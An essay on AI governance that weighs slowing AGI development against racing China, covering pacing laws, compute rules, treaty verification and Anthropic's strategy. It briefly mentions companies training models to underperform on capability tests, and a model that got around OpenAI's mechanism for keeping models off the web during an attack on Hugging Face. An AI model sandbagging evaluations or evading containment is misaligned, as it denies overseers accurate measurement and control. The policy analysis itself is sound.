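The danger of war is harder to judge. Taiwan, already a possible cause of conflict, makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over research that looked harmless, but think an attack would be much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself.

The first AGI may not bring a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead. If they are right, a country could survive coming second, so it has less reason to race. It would also have less reason to start a war, although it might still start one if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to become unbeatable.

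A supporter of racing can answer that most of these dangers will arise anyway if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that no such certainty exists and that a country's own behavior affects what its opponent does. As in the stag hunt, a government that announces a race gives the other side a reason to give up on restraint.

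### How close is China, and is it racing?

AI Futures estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capability. It expects that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress depends on American work. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, so an American slowdown would slow China too.

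These figures are judgments, and Chinese researchers might find more ideas of their own if they had nobody to copy. But if the estimate is roughly right, all the American companies together could hold back for a while without losing the lead, and speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. Even a year is worth having, because in Gan's model a common rule that delays AGI by at most a year cuts the risk from 75% to 47%, even if the share of compute used for safety doesn't increase. A single American company has much less room to slow down, because its closest competitors are other American companies.

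Poor security also weakens the case for racing. AI Futures points out that American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

It is less clear whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence came almost entirely from American actors. The US government hasn't acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China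 under certain conditions.

Alibaba's road map shows that at least one large Chinese company aims to build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that China has a national program. The lack of public evidence for such a program is only moderately reassuring, because a government that wanted to win in secret would avoid leaving any. Still, it counts against treating a Chinese race as certain, which the strongest argument for racing requires. Beijing also has to guess at American intentions, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

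## How could development be slowed, and would the rules hold?

A government that wants to slow AI without handing the lead to a rival needs a rule that binds the rival too, and a way to check that the rival follows it. Hardly any such rules exist yet. Proposals range from a request for better tools to a treaty that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. The stricter ones would gain more time, but they need much more inspection and could do more harm if they failed.

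### Asking for brakes

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said this was needed because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people signed within a day or so, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers included Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist, who has argued both for and against speed. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's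 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a first for a frontier company.

The signatories wanted a working way to slow or halt development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. People who want a halt tomorrow and people who hope never to need one can both support that, which probably explains why so many signed. We therefore can't infer much from their agreement about when they would slow or halt development.

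The US government's main response so far has been a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), it asks companies to have internal controls that track dangerous abilities and test alignment, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

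Nothing in the accord limits how fast AI improves, and no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies that signed already had several of the practices in place. OpenAI, for example, had an internal mechanism for keeping models off the web, and the model behind the attack on Hugging Face got around it. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord could still help if the outside auditors get real access, because any later limit on speed would need people who can check what the companies are doing.

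### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

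In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test frontier models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as public release.
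- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The last principle, detailed in Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), is the only one that directly limits the pace of the whole industry. It is also the hardest to write into law, because somebody would have to decide how much safety matches a given gain in capability.

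Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, during which it may use a new model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Olle Häggström finds this almost laughably short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

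The same calculation for the proposed law gives 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But both totals are upper limits, because engineers can use the previous model to keep improving the next one during the wait.

Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Amodei answers that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public, so the longer wait has to bind everyone. This is a good argument for a law, but a weaker one for choosing a 14-day wait rather than a 30-day one in the meantime, since Anthropic has also put off training its next model from November to January. Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better defenses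 against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf objects to letting the companies decide at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise any that get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose severe fines.

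Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but the money to match the engineers' pay would probably come from people who have invested in the company. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

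METR's record so far is better than this comparison suggests, as its critical October review of Anthropic's risk report shows. But Anthropic could have vetoed that review, and METR could only publish the problems it found, so even honest evaluators may have no power to slow development.

By November, Amodei agreed with much of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's remaining objection is that a company would still be shaping the law that governs it. That is a reason to look for other people's drafts, but it doesn't settle whether Amodei's is bad.

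OpenAI says democratic processes should decide. This gives the decision to people with a much better claim to make it, but it also lets a company continue at full speed while they deliberate. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto anything they pass, while the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may cooperate. At the pace METR measured in November, a bill that takes a year to pass will apply to models that can handle tasks ten times as long as models could when it was drafted. Legislators could allow for this by letting an agency adjust the limits, as Amodei proposes for the waiting period.

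### Four rules a government could impose

AI Futures assumes that the US government, not the companies, would enforce the pace. It offers four options and generally recommends starting with the simplest.

| Option | What the rule limits | Who checks | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Any improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | Auditors, or whistleblowers backed by harsh penalties | Companies prepare training data in advance and jump ahead afterwards |
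| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to safety research | Auditors with wide access inside each company | Companies disguise capability research as one of the other two |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors who can see what each model is working on | Companies and auditors disagree about what counts as AI research |
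| Cap on risk | Each company's existential risk, at about 1% a month for example | Several outside assessors, whose estimates the government averages | Assessors misjudge the risk, or give in to pressure |

AI Futures thinks the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It treats the pause as a stopgap and would adopt only one of the next two options.

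However, serving customers can also advance AI. A company could have a friendly customer generate training data and send it back, or it could train on its records of what customers do. AI Futures therefore proposes barring companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside. The government would also measure capabilities regularly and tighten the shares if models improved too fast. Companies might train models to do badly on these tests, but auditors could check for this by training the models further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

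The share of compute reserved for safety research is harder to police, because safety and capability research overlap and the company knows far more than the auditor about what an experiment is for. AI Futures proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on this compute, which would avoid disputes about each experiment's purpose. A company that used the compute for capability research would then fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors.

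Publication may also make safety research less relevant, because a company won't want to run experiments on its best model if that means revealing how the model works. AI Futures suggests exempting code that would reveal a model's design. It also suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research. The government would raise the share towards 25% once the system was producing mostly safety research.

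A cap on risk comes closest to what people care about. Unlike a fixed share of compute, it would reward a company for choosing a safer but much less efficient method, or for withdrawing a misaligned model. But the cap depends on numbers that nobody can check, and even 1% a month would be a very lax limit. AI Futures points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be far worse.

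Because assessors have discretion, a government that disliked a company could also pressure them to find it dangerous. This worry isn't just theoretical, since the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. A rule about compute, by contrast, applies to every company equally, and breaches are easier to prove. If officials can't be trusted with a complicated rule, a simple one may be the better choice, even though it slows companies at a less useful time.

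The members of AI Futures disagree about whether to start strict pacing now. They agree that it should begin by the time AI can do all of a company's coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They also agree that companies and the government should already be running mild trials.

### From one country to a treaty

A rule that binds only American companies can probably gain about a year before China catches up. An agreement that includes China could gain years or even decades. AI Futures imagines such an agreement coming before serious domestic regulation in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, and engineers modify chips so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Compute would pile up during a long agreement, so the scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to stop either side from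 racing ahead if the agreement collapses.

The strictest detailed proposal comes from MIRI's governance team. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. They think an American pause would gain only about six months, and a pause by the two countries alone perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so they want nearly every country to join.

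The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another of that size.

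To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and place any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and half of that speed is usable, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster wouldn't be much of a threat at first.

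Better algorithms would let small clusters of chips train more capable AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the number would be 81 times lower after four years, and a training run that takes 16 chips four years today would take them about 18 days. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Without that ban, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers.

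Most people will find the treaty's ban on research objectionable, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They would also keep the treaty in force until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues wanted to stop development before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, because once such an AI existed, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI now does part of that research, so a treaty signed today would probably need the more invasive controls they hoped to avoid.

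The United States and China have agreed to far more modest measures. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two countries had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements.

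A hotline does not limit anyone's development, but it could make a later agreement easier by helping each side tell an accident from an attack and by giving officials practice at sharing facts they would rather keep secret. Letting foreign inspectors into a data center would still be a much bigger step.

### What inspectors can see

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Governments can check sales records, measure power consumption and search for data centers with ordinary and infrared satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds many of the same measures in several of them.

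After finding a data center, inspectors still have to determine whether its chips are running an existing model or training a new one, ideally without seeing customers' conversations or the company's secrets. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are used. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends this kind of verification technology because it would let governments that distrust each other make agreements. The technology is worth investing in even for people who oppose a pause today, because it costs little and takes time to develop.

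Research is harder to monitor than compute, and a ban can't stop people from thinking of new ideas. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test those ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people currently have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. As AI takes over the research, more of the work will happen on chips that inspectors can watch, but a secret project would need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

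The closest precedent may be the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear forces, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The treaty suggests that distrust need not prevent an AI agreement, since the two countries were bitter rivals and still accepted inspections. But it gives less reason to expect an AI agreement to last, because missiles, unlike AI, don't become three times as useful every year.

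In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), economist Li Gan models two countries, one ahead of the other. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so the leader stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests, which makes it easier for the leader to pause. An agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating.

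Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can reach the frontier faster. Gan's model of a single laboratory assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Under those assumptions, if a secret project would need 12 months to reach the frontier when the pause begins, one that starts a year later would need about six months, and one that starts after two years would need about three. If the other country needs three months to discover the project and respond, the agreement stops being safe after two years. Halving that response time would add only one more year.

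Gan finds that an agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries also carry out matching safety research and verify it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These figures depend on his assumptions about growth, but they are far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might require. Anyone who wants a pause that long should probably try to limit the production of chips as well as their use. Scher and colleagues chose to let existing chips and chip factories continue, partly because it would be much harder to win political support for destroying them.

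### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's paper on timing lists many ways a pause could make things worse. Most involve bad timing, less careful developers, political conflict or a pause that nobody can end.

A pause that comes too early may achieve little and leave people unwilling to accept another when they need it. AI Futures answers that early pacing also sets a precedent and gives officials practice, and that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or fail to notice when to act. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. These are strong reasons to begin with modest measures, such as a small safety share and embedded auditors, but a burdensome early halt could still exhaust the public's patience.

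A pause can also shift development to people who take less care. Cautious companies obey while others continue abroad, in secret or under military control, and unused compute builds up that whoever breaks the pause first can use. The usual answer is to include more countries and inspect them more thoroughly. A short domestic pause is also much less risky than a long one, because development can speed up again if China gets close. Scher and colleagues argue that waiting makes the problem worse, since chips will spread to more places and governments may start building large secret facilities that probably don't exist yet.

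The political effects are harder to predict. A campaign for a pause could provoke companies and their allies into dismissing all safety concerns, and enforcing a pause could lead to war. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but they allow countries to use "other means" to disrupt a project that continues. That threat may work against a small state but would be extremely dangerous against China or the United States, so each of those two would stay in the agreement mainly because it knows the other would resume development if it left. Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that a race to superintelligence also gives countries reasons to attack, without any rules or inspectors to calm suspicions.

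Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent, or a government could use its powers to track chips and question researchers to oppress people. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also propose limiting inspectors' powers and publishing information about how officials use them. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is 50 years away, people would live under the inspections for decades to prevent a concentration of power that wasn't imminent.

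How a pause ends matters as much as how it begins. If it expires on a fixed date unless governments renew it, supporters have to keep persuading governments to do so, and one impatient government can end it before the research is done. If it lasts until experts agree that superintelligence is safe, opponents have to persuade those experts, and a few determined doubters could keep it going indefinitely. Scher and colleagues prefer conditions to a date because they consider a premature end the greater danger. People who give more weight to the 62 million deaths a year would want a date, or at least a regular vote.

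## Does money or work put into AGI do more good than harm?

Governments can decide how fast a whole industry moves. A single funder, researcher or company has much less influence, and has to ask what its own money or work will change. That contribution might affect when AGI arrives, how likely it is to go well, or who builds it first. It often affects more than one of these, and some of the effects may be good and others bad.

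### Would someone else have done it?

People defend working on dangerous AI by arguing that if they turned the job down, someone else would take it, so nothing would change. The same "replaceability" argument applies to surgeons. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has probably not saved 100 lives, because somebody else would otherwise have performed many of them.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, explains what is wrong with this reasoning in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and apologizes for being slow to correct it. Replaceability makes a person's real effect smaller than it looks, but nobody knows how much smaller. If half the effect of doing great harm remains, that is still a great harm. Many people also think it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it.

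Frontier AI companies hire quickly and pay very well, which suggests that the people they hire are hard to replace. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a person who gets an offer will probably do the job better than the next candidate. So a good researcher who turns down a job slightly slows the company if the job is in capabilities, or slightly weakens its safety team if the job is in safety.

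Investors are easier to replace. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). If a worried investor declined to buy $1 million of those shares, somebody else almost certainly bought them. A $1 million grant to a small safety group is much harder to replace, because few people offer such grants.

Safety work can be replaceable too. In 2014, Tomasik expected society to do more of it as AI became more prominent, which limited the value of starting early. Public attention came sooner than he had imagined. But if AGI is only a few years away, others will have little time to do what today's researchers leave undone.

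### One day or one part in a million

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. One brings AGI forward by a day, and the other lowers the chance of catastrophe by one part in a million. Assume that nobody else would pay for either, that AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that a good AGI would immediately end death from aging and disease and remove every other extinction risk. These assumptions are generous to the case for speeding up AGI.

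The first group to count is the 8 billion people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. Bringing a good outcome forward by a day saves 170,000 × 0.8 = 136,000 lives on average, which is 17 times the 8,000 saved by lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million.

If later generations count too, and humanity would last a billion years after a good outcome, one millionth of that future is 1,000 years, while the earlier start adds less than a day. The safety grant is then worth more than 400,000 times as much, unless humanity might go extinct for other reasons while it waits.

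| Who counts | Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Value of a day, as an equivalent fall in the chance of catastrophe | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Ignored | 17 in a million | AGI a day earlier |
| All later generations | None | 0.000002 in a million | Safety |
| All later generations | 0.01% | 0.2 in a million | Safety |
| All later generations | 0.1% | 2.2 in a million | AGI a day earlier |

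So someone who cares about later generations could still prefer the earlier date if they think the world is very dangerous without AGI.

But the table assumes that AGI would be just as safe if it arrived a day earlier. If safety work lowers the 20% risk by a tenth each year, it removes two percentage points in the first year, or about 55 in a million each day. In every row, losing a day of that work does more harm than the earlier arrival does good. Among people alive today, arriving a day earlier would cause about 440,000 expected deaths and prevent 136,000.

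Whether people alive today gain or lose from an earlier AGI depends on the assumed rate of safety progress. They gain if the risk falls by less than about 0.6 percentage points a year and lose if it falls faster.

A funder might instead try to change who builds AGI first. Suppose AGI has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe if a careful developer builds it first and a 25% chance if a careless one does. Raising the careful developer's chance of being first by one in 100,000 would do as much good as the safety grant. But if the money also brings AGI forward by a day, that chance would have to rise by about one in 1,800 to make up for the lost safety work.

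One researcher could affect thousands of expected deaths, even with a tiny share of the work. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a year of that person's work would bring AGI forward by about an hour and a half. With the same assumptions, that would cause about 27,000 expected deaths among people alive today and prevent about 8,000.

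The real effect is probably much smaller than this estimate, because the field has grown and researchers often duplicate one another's work. But even a hundredth of the estimate would outweigh most of the other good or harm a person does. The adviser's better argument was that someone who learns from capability work may later contribute much more to safety. In this example, the later work would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than two in a million for each year spent on capability to offset the harm. The adviser also said that the 1/6,000 argument doesn't apply to large laboratories or funders.

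### Changing the order instead of the speed

Buterin's plan to speed up defensive technologies is a recent form of differential development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. For example, Bostrom wanted defenses against nanotechnology weapons to be ready before many states could build such weapons. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order in which they do so can make a large difference.

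Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in general. They wanted progress on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety to outpace progress on capability.

Tomasik argues in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that this would benefit people with very different values. He imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. They would have chosen its goals with less knowledge, worse political institutions and harsher social norms than we have. Almost everyone today, whatever their values, can be glad that those people didn't get the chance, and our descendants might feel the same way about us.

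The argument can hold even if economic growth encourages trade, democracy and tolerance, because growth also brings AGI closer. Tomasik therefore asks how much wisdom society gains for each step in technology rather than each year. He suspects that slower growth gives people more time to adapt at each step, much as crystals that grow slowly have fewer defects. This is only an analogy, and he admits that stagnation or war could make people less cooperative.

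Not everybody gains from waiting. A person who will die this year doesn't, and neither does a company or government that expects to win the race and impose its own goals.

Tomasik also warns that if thoughtful people slow down while everyone else carries on, the thoughtful people will have less chance of shaping the result. He guessed that the United States slowing its technology while China did not would matter much less than the world's overall pace. But he wrote that more than ten years ago, when neither country seemed close to AGI, so the worry about one country slowing down alone deserves more weight now.

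Protective work is also hard to separate from dangerous work, since safety research can make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the whole field. Tomasik found similar problems outside AI research. Better forecasting could help governments foresee AI risks, but armies could use it in an arms race, and education spreads wisdom but also produces more engineers.

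A project that improves safety but also speeds up AGI can still be worth funding. In the earlier example, a safety project that brings AGI forward by a day helps people alive today if its safety results lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 38 in a million, which is the 55 lost through less time for safety work minus the 17 gained from earlier cures. If later generations count and other extinction risks are small, the results have to lower the chance by about 55 in a million.

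Some work is easier to classify as helpful or harmful. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, while scaling up models probably does the most to bring AGI closer. It considers work done after a model's main training less worrying, in advice last substantially updated in 2024. This distinction is weaker now that AI does part of AI research, because any improvement that makes a model better at research can speed up the development of the next one.

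### Building frontier AI to make it safer

Anthropic was founded on the idea that a company can reduce the danger from AI by building it. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible, publishes its safety methods, and relies on competition to make rivals copy them. He says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

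His main example is hiring. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though it also gives a company more influence over its rivals. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this strategy overall, despite many mistakes.

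Some evidence supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI now leads the industry in risk assessment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and it is a good sign for Amodei's theory that a rival has overtaken Anthropic on a safety measure.

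But the index also gives failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Competition can also weaken standards. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses.

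In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its most demanding promise. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

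Anthropic also found its capability thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to rule out a high risk, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. The company hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but governments moved slowly. Some of its planned safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, may be impossible for one company to build.

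Anthropic replaced the old commitment with public safety goals, on which it grades itself, and with risk reports like the one METR reviewed.

Anthropic's reason for the change is serious, because a careful company may achieve little by stopping if only the winner's safety matters. But rivals were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Like any commitment to pause, this one would have mattered most when the company wanted to continue. Anthropic can still slow down voluntarily, and has done so since the change, but it now has to decide each time whether to pause.

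The race to the top probably works best for practices that cost little compared with a company's revenue. A long pause could let competitors overtake the leading company, and better recruitment would hardly make up for that.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

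Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center mainly accuses Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that Anthropic was pitching investors on an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" as early as 2023.

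The signatories include MIRI's Nate Soares, leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement. They want AGI developed at very different speeds, so their agreement shows widespread distrust of Anthropic but is little help in choosing a pace. The statement includes no call for a pause, but Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that make its competitors stop too.

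The charges are good reasons not to take Anthropic's safety reputation on trust, but they don't refute Amodei's claim that the world would be more dangerous without the company. Testing that claim would require estimating how much Anthropic has sped up AGI and how much safer it has made other companies.

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic brings AGI forward by six months. If the risk is 20% and safety work would lower it by a tenth each year, losing six months of that work would leave the risk about one percentage point higher. Anthropic's influence would have to lower the risk by more than that to benefit later generations, which seems possible. But if safety research were as productive as in Gan's main scenario, six more months would cut the risk from 20% to about 12%, so Anthropic would have to lower it by more than about eight points.

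METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but we can't infer from this how much faster the whole field is moving. Companies compete for the same chips and researchers, so part of Anthropic's gain may come from slowing its rivals. But its progress may also push them to go faster.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares says he isn't sure whether it is moral for people to build dangerous technology if they think they can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure they have an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances". By that standard, Amodei's proposals for binding speed limits count in his favor, while the lobbying his critics describe counts against him. So does his continued view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because a leading company could do a great deal to make one feasible.

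### What a researcher should choose

Each view suggests a different career. The last row describes someone who counts only people alive today and expects safety research to achieve very little before AGI arrives.

| View | Capability research | Safety research | Policy work | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | Can be justified at a careful company | Strongly favored, especially with access to the best models | Favored, if rules bind every company | Gives up a chance to improve the industry |
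| Criticism of Anthropic | Its safety reputation is no excuse | Useful, but that reputation is no reason to do it there | Favored, if independent of the company | Better than helping it race |
| Differential development | Usually avoid | Favored if it protects more than it accelerates | Favored, especially to restrain an arms race | Better than capability work, but less useful than protective work |
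| Speed for people alive today | Favored | Useful only if unusually productive | Oppose delay | Gives up lives that earlier cures could save |

80,000 Hours advises against jobs whose main effect is to accelerate AGI, which is a sensible rule of thumb for most people worried about catastrophe. Fundraising, marketing and recruitment help a company move faster, as research does, so 80,000 Hours advises against these jobs too unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. A safety researcher can have a better reason to join a frontier company, because it offers stronger models, more compute and more experienced colleagues.

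Policy work could be at least as valuable. If a law would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, raising its chance of passing by one in 100,000 would do as much good as the safety grant in the example. But a badly designed law could shift development to less careful companies, so anyone promoting a law would also need good reason to think it would work.

Refusing to fund or work on AGI does little by itself to change when it arrives, but a public resignation can have wider effects. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was soon discussing the resignation in a television interview. A safety researcher who leaves quietly has no such influence and may only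 weaken the team.

People who join a frontier company should prepare to leave before they have a reason to. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping enough savings to quit and staying close to people outside the company, because pay and colleagues can change a person's judgment. Writing down in advance what would make them resign would also help. Someone who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause had to decide in February 2026 whether to resign, possibly with a large part of their pay in the company's shares.
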